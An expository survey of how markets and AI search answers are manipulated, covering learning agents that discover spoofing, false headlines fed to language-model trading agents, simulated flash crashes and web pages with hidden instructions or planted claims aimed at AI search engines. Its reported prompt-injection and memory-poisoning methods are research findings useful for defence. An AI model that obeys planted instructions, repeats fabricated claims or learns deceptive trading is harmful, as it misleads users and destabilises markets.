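| Unrestricted learner | 61,764 | −756,587 | 3,413 | 10,510 | 0.755 |
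| Learner steered by the detector | 21,871 | −83,964 | 227 | 1,263 | 0.043 |

The unrestricted learner discovered spoofing without any prompting. In the version shown, it used orders of 2,500 shares. With orders of 1,500, it made about $121,000 a day. Multiplying each group's average by its number of traders gives a combined loss of about $7 million a day for the ten book readers. The learner kept less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the book.

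Byrd had given the learner a short list of possible actions that included the two it needed, large passive bids and cancellation. But any realistic trading agent would have those actions too. The learner without them made less than 1% as much money.

The last row of the table shows a possible remedy. Before each action, a detector scored how much the action would make the learner's recent orders look like spoofing, and a high score made the learner less likely to choose it. Another version reduced the reward for profitable trades that followed suspicious sequences, with similar results. Byrd concludes that the steered learner was profitable without spoofing. The other columns give reason to doubt this, because the learner made about forty times as much as the honest trader, and a typical book reader still lost about fifty times as much as it did alongside the honest trader. The learner may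 have found a legitimate strategy that the honest rule lacked, or a form of deception that the detector had not learned to recognise. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can only inhibit what the detector recognises.

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, reach a similar conclusion from a mathematical model and argue that it applies to any learning algorithm. The trader in their model posts orders on both sides of the book but wants to trade on only one. Each order is unobjectionable on its own, and manipulation arises only when the algorithm places them in a particular sequence. They find that conditions on the Nasdaq stock exchange favour algorithms learning to do this.

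The law against spoofing depends on intent. Byrd points out that, under CFTC guidance, reckless trading does not count as spoofing, so an owner whose program learned to spoof by accident might not have broken the rule Coscia went to prison for breaking. A duty to test trading algorithms before using them would apply regardless of the owner's intent.

### Thin markets and busy ones

The formula for imbalance suggests that false orders should have less effect in a deep market, and Gu and colleagues found this in simulations. They used 12 learners, 12 traders who ignored the book, a spoofer, and a market maker, which continually offers both to buy and to sell. They created nine markets with different liquidity (the ease of trading large amounts without moving the price) by changing how closely the market maker spaced its orders and how near it placed them to the security's underlying value.

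A spoofer could at best offer its units at 10 price steps above the estimated value in the most liquid market, compared with 140 steps above it in the least liquid. The market maker hindered the spoofer in two ways. Its offers to sell gave the learners evidence that low bids could succeed, which offset the false evidence that they could not. Those offers also undercut the spoofer's own, so buyers who had been fooled often bought from the market maker instead.

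In the most liquid market, a spoofer that updated its orders about every 50 time steps earned 34.5% more than one that updated them about every 167. In the least liquid market, it earned 12.6% more. The slower spoofer also had more of its false orders trade by accident, especially in illiquid markets.

Liquid markets don't necessarily have the least spoofing. In *Spoofing in Equilibrium*, Williams and Skrzypacz (2021) predict from a theoretical model that spoofing should be most common at intermediate liquidity. Gu and colleagues measured how much a spoofer could earn in a given market, whereas Williams and Skrzypacz modelled how often traders would choose to spoof, so both results can be right. Korea Exchange records cited by Wang and colleagues fit the view that thin markets are more attractive to spoofers, who usually targeted volatile shares in small companies there. But the E-mini was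 among the most liquid futures contracts in the world when Sarao chose it. Because the market was so deep, he needed false orders worth up to $200 million to tilt the order book. His program kept those orders away from the best price, so he could post them with little risk of having to trade.

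## False headlines and news-reading trading agents

An attacker can make many traders buy or sell at once by faking news, without placing any orders. Two false headlines have each moved the whole US stock market within minutes.

### The 2013 tweet and the 2025 headline

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,554, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). International Business Times reported that the S&P 500 fell 0.93%, a paper loss that Reuters put at $136.5 billion. Prices dropped for about two minutes and recovered almost as fast once the agency disowned the tweet. Press Herald reported that a group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility.

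By 2013, trading programs had been reading the news for years. Gandel (2013) explains in *Tweet Retreat* that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold versions of their articles with sentiment scores for individual words, so that a program could add up the scores and judge whether the news was good or bad. From 2009, another company, Streambase, let trading firms feed tweets into their programs.

Accounts differ on whether such programs started the fall. Zarroli (2013) reported in *Fake Tweet Causes Financial Markets To Drop* that the trader Joe Saluzzi blamed high-speed computer trading because prices dropped so quickly. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Gandel that the first high-frequency firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Most algorithms respond within milliseconds, so he thought that people had sold first and programs had then followed the falling price. He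 also found that a fifth of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds. Hunsader's account is stronger because it rests on measured times rather than a general impression of speed, but it does not rule out that slower programs read the tweet.

The second headline was also false, but it may not have been an attack. On 7 April 2025, after new US tariffs had pushed share prices down for days, a report spread that the White House adviser Kevin Hassett had said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause. The market's value swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m., according to Michigan Public (2025). The Journal put the rise in the S&P 500 at nearly 6%, while Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*, put it at over 7%. The market lost nearly all of the gain after the White House denied the report.

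Czopek (2025) reconstructed the sequence in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*. At about 8:30 a television host asked Hassett about a pause, and he answered noncommittally. Prices began to climb at 10:09. The first post on X that Czopek found appeared at 10:11, from an account with fewer than 700 followers, whose owner later said that trading desks had been circulating the headline since 10:09. An account with 850,000 followers repeated it at 10:13. CNBC then mentioned it while trying to explain the rally, and Reuters published a story crediting CNBC. Nobody has traced the original headline, which may simply have been a garbled version of the interview. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries.

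The owner of the larger account told the *Wall Street Journal* that the market's movement had helped convince them that the headline was true. People were using the false report to explain the rally, and the rally had become evidence for the report. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, citing the *Journal*, reports that the headlines also triggered high-frequency trading. That does not establish how much of the buying came from programs, or whether those programs were responding to words or to prices.

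### Fabricated news and a single agent

An agent built on a language model can read a whole article and place an order based on it. In 2026, Robinhood, Interactive Brokers and Public.com began offering AI agents to ordinary investors. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how often an outsider who can only post in public could change such an agent's decisions.

Their main agent was a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Its input was prices, technical indicators, its current position and news about one of 15 US stocks, with instructions to follow trends. It returned an order to buy, sell or hold. The researchers added a planted text to the news and counted the attack as a success if the type or size of the order changed. When they ran the agent 150 times without a planted text, the order never changed. The study covered about 10,000 decisions.

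Fabricated news succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 14% for prompt injections, which are texts that try to give the agent new instructions. A text telling the agent to abandon its strategy conflicts with its instructions, whereas a false report gives it the kind of evidence it was instructed to use. A quarter of the prompt injections tried to misuse tools that this agent did not have, which slightly exaggerates the gap. Without them, prompt injections succeeded 16% of the time.

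Of the kinds of false claim, reports of specific events had the highest success rate, at 79%, and vague claims about market mood had the lowest, at 51%. Two short reports of trouble among a company's executives changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. Adding up to 240 other headlines did not weaken the attack, though these were general market news and none contradicted the false claim. Reports that named a different company from the one being traded succeeded only 7% of the time.

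The agent responded strongly to signs of credibility. When Wang and Saxena removed either the source or the marks of urgency from one report, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the alleged event stayed the same. Hedged wording cut success by 60% to 80%. A filter cannot easily use these signs to detect false reports, because genuine breaking news also names sources and sounds urgent. The drop to zero comes from one report about one stock, with five runs for each version, so the evidence is narrow.

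The attacks' success also depended on what the agent was about to do. A fake panel of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it was about to buy and the genuine indicators already supported buying. False reports of specific events changed 69% of decisions in the first situation and 100% in the second. No attack changed the agent's order when it already owned the stock, but it had been about to sell anyway, so this is weak evidence of resistance. The average attack success rate was 28% when the agent was instructed to trade conservatively, compared with 70% when it was instructed to trade aggressively.

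Larger and newer models resisted some false news. In a test of five strong attacks on five stocks, the success rate was 65% against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against the larger GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5, a reasoning model. GPT-4o ignored fake indicators and fake agreement between sources, which it could check against genuine data. False reports about executives, which it had no data to check against, still succeeded 93% of the time. GPT-5 ignored these reports for the two stocks it did not own, but they changed its decision in 33% to 100% of runs for the three it owned.

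Most of these tests attached a label marking the planted text as adversarial, which no real attacker would do. Wang and Saxena therefore replayed 12 of their strongest false reports on three stocks, with and without the label:

| Model | Success with label | Success as an ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
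| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have looked immune in a test that used only labelled reports. The researchers also moved the unlabelled reports from the end of the news to the beginning, so the label may not explain the whole difference. All the models in the study are older or smaller than the best available in late 2026. Wang and Saxena argue that retail traders would choose cheap, fast models anyway, because a news item loses its trading value within minutes.

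Some trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena tried three arrangements. In a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to a trader. In a hierarchy, three analysts separately study the company's finances, technical indicators and market sentiment, and an aggregator combines their reports for the trader. In a debate, three analysts exchange views for two rounds before the trader acts.

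| Arrangement | Success, measured against the single agent's normal decision | Success, measured against the arrangement's own normal decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
| Chain | 28% | 31% |
| Hierarchy | 9% | 10% |
| Debate | 74% | 84% |

The false claim appeared in an intermediate agent's output in every run, so none of the arrangements filtered it out. In the hierarchy, the trader received a hedged summary and usually did not act on it. In the debate, the analysts' exchange made the claim look like a consensus. The hierarchy may also be slow to act on true reports. The researchers checked for this only with ordinary news, not with a genuine scandal, and the ordinary news led the single agent to trade just one of the eight stocks.

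A false headline can change an agent's trades without costing the victim money. In a replay of two months of trading in six stocks, each false report led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power in the direction the attacker chose. A single report made little difference to the final balance. A campaign of repeated good news left the agent $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock happened to rise, while repeated bad news cost it $309. To profit from such a campaign, the attacker would need money and a brokerage account to trade against the victims.

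Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, found a clearer loss when they replayed one month of trading in about 100 Nasdaq stocks. An agent that chose its own tools and steps returned 11.59% with genuine news, 7.81% without the added news and 5.26% with coordinated fake news. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, returned 5.83% with fake news, close to its normal result. It was steadier partly because it invested only 27% of its money on average, against 69% for the first agent. The replay left out trading costs, and one month is too short to separate the effect of the fake news from luck with any confidence.

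### When many agents read the same commentary

Individual mistakes disturb a market only if they don't cancel out. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) divides each agent's order into a part that responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder. If the remainders are correlated, adding agents soon stops averaging them out, just as the effective number of independent agents levels off.

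To measure that correlation, the researchers gave seven language models 64 market scenarios. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021. Averaging any number of such models would not bring the variance below 0.010, so a large group reduces it only about as much as two independent traders would.

The remainders were more strongly correlated between more capable models, as measured by two general rankings unrelated to trading. Whether two models came from the same developer made no significant difference. The link with capability fits Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models share more wrong answers. But the trading result comes from 21 pairs of only seven models, so the pairs are not independent observations. Weak models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with every other model even if they had the same underlying tendencies.

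Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. Language-model traders received a noisy estimate of that value and traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. After each round, the price moved in proportion to net buying per trader.

With accurate information, replacing noise traders with language models brought the price closer to the true value. When language models made up the whole market, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that placed larger orders in response to a given mispricing left smaller errors. Acting alike helped because the agents were all pushing the price towards the true value.

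The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high. Pricing errors now grew as language models took over more of the market, reaching five to seven times the level in a market of noise traders at full participation. When the true value jumped, the agents often concluded that the asset was overpriced and sold it. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

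This is good evidence that shared misinformation can reverse the benefit of shared competence, but the test was severe. The agents saw no dissenting comments, and the comments they did see told them to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment mixed false evidence with instructions. The evidence that better models create more risk is weaker than the evidence that misinformation does. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, traded in the wrong direction most often, but the misleading comments increased price swings less in its market than in the others. The evidence linking capability to correlation comes from the separate test of 64 scenarios.

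### How many agents it takes to cause a crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, put newer models into a simulated market and looked for the population size at which a false headline causes a crash. They first gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a position of 300 shares and an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the entire position. Removing credibility cues from the news had a sharp effect on the older agent, but these models sold even though the report named no source, which suggests that the effect does not hold for every model and claim.

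The models differed more on old hoaxes. All three always sold on a fake press release from 2000 that had cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold on a version of the 2013 tweet and on a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna almost always held its shares in those two cases, usually replying that the news needed confirmation.

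The test version of the 2013 tweet referred to "the President" without naming Obama. When his name was restored, Gemini sold 28% of the time instead of 96%, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini had apparently recognised a famous hoax, which would not help it with a new one. A test that reuses well-known hoaxes can therefore overstate a model's judgment.

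The simulated stock has a true value of $100. Its price moves each second by an amount proportional to net buying, plus a little noise. "Value traders", who know the true value, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price falls below it. If other traders steadily sell s shares a second, the price therefore settles where the value traders buy just as many, at about

s / 80 dollars below the true value

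A conventional sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes is 200 shares a second, so this rule predicts that the price will fall by $2.50. In the simulation, it fell by 2.6%.

Four hundred agents with 300 shares each own the same 120,000 shares, but they sell them faster. Each agent decides once every four minutes, an interval Wang and Saxena took from a popular open-source trading system. If the headline reaches 14 in 15 agents and they all sell within one four-minute cycle, they sell about 467 shares a second, and the rule predicts a fall of $5.80. The simulated price fell by 9.6% on average, because orders arrived 300 shares at a time and the market became thinner as prices grew more volatile.

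Wang and Saxena defined a flash crash as a price fall to at least 5% below the true value. With DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, it caused a crash in every run for all three models. In a separate check, Luna made new decisions as the simulated price moved, instead of following its recorded tendencies. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400, just as it had with the recorded tendencies.

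Agents could also make other shocks worse without any attacker. A large outside sale, modelled on the one in the 2010 flash crash, lowered the price by 9.2% with no agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, which sold more as the price fell. Luna agents did not trade on price changes alone and did not deepen the fall.

### Controls outside the model

The table gives the average deepest fall, in percent, with 400 DeepSeek agents under different controls.

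| Control | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Large outside sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents present | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Second source required | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Loss limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Automatic order freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Freeze and loss limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| US exchange pause | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |

Requiring a second source stops the false headline completely in this model, because no other outlet confirms it. In practice, another outlet may copy the story, as Reuters did in 2025. When the check failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, the market still crashed in 80% to 100% of runs. The check also does not stop agents from selling because the price is falling.

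The automatic freeze blocks an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for the language model to respond. It worked against all three shocks. It also raised false alarms, about 0.6 per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 with 400 Gemini agents. The Gemini agents' own buying sometimes moved the price enough to trigger the freeze.

The loss limits stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, but they don't make it sell. When Wang and Saxena replaced them with stop-loss orders, which sell automatically at the same threshold, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Each wave of selling pushed more agents past their thresholds. A precaution that is sensible for one investor can be dangerous when a whole population adopts it.

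US exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average. In the simulation, the false headline never triggered this pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over several minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

Spreading the agents' decisions out over time reduced crashes more than mixing models did. With an equal mix of the three models, 200 agents crashed the market in 92% of runs. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the crash rate was 0% with 200 agents and 13% with 400, but it rose to 97% with 600. Giving DeepSeek agents five different investing styles cut the rate to 4% with 200 agents, but 400 still crashed the market every time. These changes raised the number of agents needed for a crash but did not prevent crashes in larger populations.

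The thresholds are for a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 agent-run accounts Robinhood had reported by September 2026, but the comparison assumes that all 1,500 hold the same stock and trade it with the same model. In the simulation, only the agents read the headline, and the value traders are always willing to buy. Real investors might panic too, or wait for confirmation before buying, and either would deepen the fall. Real agents with different holdings would sell less. The figures are more useful for comparing controls than for predicting how many agents could crash a real stock.

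### Warnings and real events

Central bankers and economists began to worry about correlated AI traders before these experiments. In his speech *Monsters in the deep*, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued that neural-network trading systems could make markets more efficient in good times but also more brittle and more correlated. He asked whether a tiny change in prices, caused by bad luck or malice, could abruptly flip a system from buying to selling. He called for internal trading limits and human oversight with a kill switch. He stressed that he was describing a possible future, not anything he saw in the market at the time.

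Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, offer a model of how AI could make a run on the financial system more likely. Investors choose whether to stay or to run, for example by selling assets or withdrawing funding. Staying costs c and brings in b if there is no crisis. A fraction μ of investors use AI and can always get out in time, while the others succeed with probability p. A run occurs when the system's strength, measured as the share of investors whose departure it can survive, is below

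θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. With no AI investors, θ* is 0.30. If half the investors use AI, θ* rises to 0.40, because faster traders make it more urgent for everyone else to leave early. A system that can survive the departure of 35% of its investors is safe in the first case but suffers a run in the second.

In Danielsson and Uthemann's account, investors can use a public signal to coordinate when it is precise compared with what each of them knows privately, and either calm or a run can then become self-fulfilling. They infer that a small, coordinated burst of misinformation could tip the system into a crisis. The formula above doesn't include false news, so this is a plausible extension of the theory, and they don't estimate how much misinformation it would take.

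Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, suggest that AI traders that interpret market data in similar ways could make varied forecasts in normal times but converge under stress, so diversity in calm markets may offer little reassurance. They present the convergence as a hypothesis and have not tested it on language models.

Official concern had grown by 2026. According to Wang and Saxena's crash study, the Bank of England publicly warned in the middle of that year that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents. None of these works reports a real crash caused by an attack on language-model traders. The closest real precedent for a deliberate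 attack is the 2013 tweet, which worked on a market of people and much simpler programs.

The controls that worked in the simulation were mostly missing from the research systems that Wang and Saxena examined. None of the 15 published designs could halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none of the seven with released code enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. The released systems are prototypes that cannot place orders on their own, so anyone who connects one to a brokerage account has to add these limits. For conventional trading algorithms, US rules require brokers to block orders above preset limits, and EU rules require a way to cancel all outstanding orders at once.

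## Search rankings, link farms and AI answers

A search engine applies one ranking rule to the whole web for all its users, so anyone who works out the rule can build pages to suit it and change the results for everyone who types a similar query. The manipulated ranking can last for months, whereas a false headline usually stops working within minutes, once someone denies it.

### PageRank and link farms

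Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published their original rule in 1998. PageRank counts a link to a page as a vote for it, and votes from high-scoring pages count for more. The score of page A is

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

where T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d is a damping factor, usually set at 0.85. The score reflects how often someone would land on the page if they kept clicking links at random and, 15% of the time, jumped to a random page instead.

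A page that nobody links to scores 0.15. A link farm is a set of pages that exist only to link to a target. Suppose a spammer creates 1,000 pages that nobody else links to, each linking only to the target. Each page passes on 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, so the target scores 0.15 + 127.5 = 127.65, or 851 times as much as a page with no incoming links. If the target links back to all 1,000 pages and nowhere else, part of its score returns to it through them, which raises its score to 460, about 3,067 times the minimum.

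A single link from a page that scores 150 and has no other outgoing links would also add 127.5. If that page had 50 outgoing links, each would add only 2.55. Spammers could therefore either make thousands of worthless pages or pay for links on established ones.

### J.C. Penney and Penguin

In February 2011 David Segal reported in the New York Times that J.C. Penney, an American department store chain, had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". A search expert working with the newspaper found 2,015 pages with suspicious links to the store, many on sites unrelated to clothes or furniture. J.C. Penney denied authorising the links and fired its search consultants. Google manually demoted the store, which fell from first place to 71st for "Samsonite carry on luggage" in about two hours.

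Google could not police the whole web by hand, so in April 2012 it released an automated update, known as Penguin, which demoted sites that used link schemes or stuffed their pages with keywords. Google expected it to noticeably affect about 3.1% of searches in English. Penguin originally ran only from time to time, so a demoted site could wait months to recover. Since 2016 it has run continuously, and it mostly ignores spam links instead of demoting the whole site. Ignoring those links also made it harder to sabotage a rival by buying spam links to its site.

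Google also made its ranking rule harder to predict. It combined PageRank with more than 200 other signals, changed them often and disclosed few details. In 2016 it stopped showing PageRank scores to the public. Spammers could still publish test pages and watch where they ranked, but they could no longer calculate a page's rank in advance. EU law requires search companies to disclose their main ranking criteria, but exempts details that would help people manipulate the results.

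### One answer for many readers

An AI search engine, such as Perplexity or ChatGPT's search mode, turns a question into search queries, retrieves some pages and has a language model write an answer that cites them. On an ordinary results page, a reader may notice that the only results are blogs and fringe forums. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) points out that a written answer hides this. A spam page at the top of a list of links misleads only people who click on it and believe it, but an AI answer can pass on its claims to people who never open the page.

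Link spammers usually have to run or hack websites and build links between them, according to *GEOHunter* (2026). To influence an AI answer, an attacker only has to get an article into the set of pages the engine retrieves, and can post it on a platform that the engine already treats as reliable.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, measured how many such platforms are open to anyone. They put a set of questions in Chinese and English to ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Google, Grok, Doubao and DeepSeek, and collected 17,211 citations. Each service's 20 most cited sites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of each service's ten most cited sites. But the services favoured different sites, so an attacker would have to post in several places to reach all ten services. For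 an average pair of services, only about a fifth of the sites on either top-20 list were on both.

### Rewriting pages for AI answers

A site owner can improve a page by making true information clearer or easier to check. The owner can also plant a false claim, such as an invented test result, which the model may accept as evidence. Or the owner can plant an instruction, such as hidden text telling the model to recommend only one product. A filter that detects instructions will not catch a false claim, because the claim looks like any other sentence on the page.

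In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the practice of rewriting pages for AI answers "generative engine optimization". They built a simple AI search engine that passed the top five Google results for each query to GPT-3.5. For each of 1,000 test queries, they picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and compared the answers. Their main measure was a page's share of the words in the answer, with more weight for words near the beginning.

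| Rewrite | Page's share of the answer (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | |
| Added quotations | 27.2 | +41% |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| Added citations | 24.6 | +27% |
| Added keywords | 17.7 | −8% |

On Perplexity, adding quotations to a page raised its share of the answer from 24.1% to 29.1%. When every page added citations, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility on average, while the top-ranked page lost 30%.

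Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, found much smaller gains when they tested whether similar rewrites made a model cite a page earlier. They used more than 1,900 queries about products, news, debates and general questions. Only 3 of 54 combinations of rewrite and subject produced a significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. For retail products, the most effective rewrite added a short summary at the top of the page, which moved the page up by 0.36 places on average. Putting the unaltered page first in the text that the model read moved it up by 2.77 places. The gains from rewriting also shrank as more competitors rewrote their pages.

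The two findings are compatible, because a page can take up more of an answer without the model citing it sooner. In the original experiment, adding quotations raised a page's share of the answer's words by about as much as its position-adjusted share, so almost all of the gain was in length. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, rejects the often repeated claim that rewriting increases visibility by 40%, describing the figure as the highest result on one measure in one setup.

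Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, tested newer engines on real web pages. They invented 80 brands and published six pages for each, with the same specifications but different descriptions and reviews. One page was the original, and the other five each came from a different rewriting method. They gave an AI search engine the six addresses and asked it to read and rank the pages. A method called CORE, which repeatedly revises a page in response to a model's rankings, did best. Random choice would have put each version first 17% of the time.

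| Model | CORE version first | Original first |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-6) | 76.3% | 2.5% |
| Grok (Expert mode) | 67.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Thinking | 66.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (given the text directly) | 2.6% | 44.9% |

Rewriting a page can therefore have a large effect on how current engines rank it, at least when someone tunes the rewrite against their rankings. The last round of tuning used ChatGPT's rankings. Success on one model did not guarantee success on another, since Claude usually ranked the CORE version last. Even among ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, any two models agreed on the best page for only 49% to 66% of brands.

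The results also depended on how Kong and colleagues presented the pages. With equal prices, Gemini put CORE first for 82.5% of brands when the pages were shuffled, but for only 23.8% and 28.8% in two fixed orders. CORE's page came last in one of these orders and first in the other, so its position alone cannot explain the drop. The experiment provides little evidence about retrieval, because the engines did not have to find the pages. When ChatGPT received only the address of the brand's main page, CORE's share of first places fell from 76.3% to 46.3%.

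Kong and colleagues also checked whether the rewritten descriptions contained numbers that the product specifications did not support. Their checker flagged all 80 descriptions produced by the "add statistics" method, whose prompt allows hypothetical figures. One description included an "18% improvement in heat retention". When the researchers moved flagged pages to the bottom of the rankings, this method never won.

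### Hidden instructions and the prisoner's dilemma

In 2024, planted instructions could easily steer AI search engines. For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) published 50 web pages about fictitious cameras, books and news, then asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations. Some pages contained instructions in tiny white text for the model to recommend only that page's product and not to mention the instructions.

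Bing recommended a camera 2.5 times as often when its page contained such an instruction as it did a comparable camera without one. Against cameras from real brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, the instruction raised the recommendation rate of the fictitious cameras from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real ones. An instruction on one page could also make Bing cite only a different site, though this worked at most 25% of the time. In 80% of those cases, Bing did not mention the page with the instruction, so the site that benefited could deny involvement.

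Most of the questions told the engine to search the researchers' own website. This kept the fake products out of other people's results, but it also meant that the pages did not have to rank highly. In a separate test that did not name a website, the researchers added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about their work. Both engines then often left out the laboratory's main website. Microsoft acknowledged the problem after the researchers reported it in March 2024 and said it was building more protections.

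Nestaas and colleagues then let up to four competitors plant instructions at once, which created a prisoner's dilemma. Each competitor did better by attacking, whatever the others did, but when all of them attacked, the engines recommended each product less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, which they tested through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it found several attacks.

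In an invented example, two sellers get 50 customers a day each if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 80 and the other gets 10. If both attack, each gets 30. Each seller does better by attacking whatever the other does (80 instead of 50, or 30 instead of 10), but if both attack, each gets 20 fewer customers than if neither had. When the same sellers compete every day, the threat of retaliation can deter them from attacking. If the other seller retaliates every day from then on, a seller who attacks gains 30 customers on the first day and loses 20 on every later day. This leaves the attacker worse off overall if it values tomorrow's customers at more than 60% of today's. But retaliation requires knowing who attacked, and hidden text makes that difficult.

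*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) analyses a repeated game of this kind and finds that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to manipulate. It suggests making manipulation more expensive and rewarding sites for long-term honesty. Raising the expense matters because a line of hidden text costs almost nothing to add, so it can be worthwhile even if it seldom works. For product listings, *E-GEO* (2025) reports that adding a short warning about questionable content to the model's instructions puts overt manipulation at a disadvantage.

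Some companies have begun to plant instructions directly in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) described links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt can tell the assistant to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend it in later conversations. Some of the links were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". *‘Summarize With AI’ Buttons Used To Poison AI Recommendations* (Search Engine Journal) reports that Microsoft found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. A button affects only the people who click on it, but the bias can last if the assistant stores the instruction. Microsoft counted attempts and said their effectiveness varied, so the figures don't show how many recommendations changed.

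### Planted claims on current engines

False claims are easiest to plant in a data void, a subject on which a search finds little or nothing reliable. Guerra and colleagues created 56 such subjects and published one page on each, including a page with the claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the subjects.

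The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source. The rate was 42.3% for the 41 pages on an established website or on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google, so the other 15 pages, on new sites that nobody had submitted, must have almost never appeared. Wording a question sceptically helped only slightly. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used a planted page included a warning.

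These questions contained the unusual terms the attacker had chosen. The researchers assumed that the attacker had already persuaded people to look up the subject, for instance by mentioning an invented supplement in a parents' forum. The 31% therefore doesn't measure how often planted pages affect ordinary searches.

Liu and colleagues posted on platforms that AI search services already cited often, such as Medium, Zhihu and YouTube. In April 2026 they published 27 articles on three topics, one per topic on each of nine platforms, and included distinctive phrases or figures they could look for in the answers. Within a week, eight of the ten services had cited the articles about an invented concept. The table counts each service's answers starting from the day it first cited one of the articles.

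| Topic | Services that cited it | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The weak result for the opinion suggests that existing coverage protects a subject, though the topics also differed in other ways. Over the full week, including the days before the first citation, only 17.5% of answers on the three topics cited an article. The researchers then tried ten more invented topics with three posts each, and nine of them got into at least one service's answers. Across all ten, 32.4% of answers cited a post and 28.8% repeated a planted detail.

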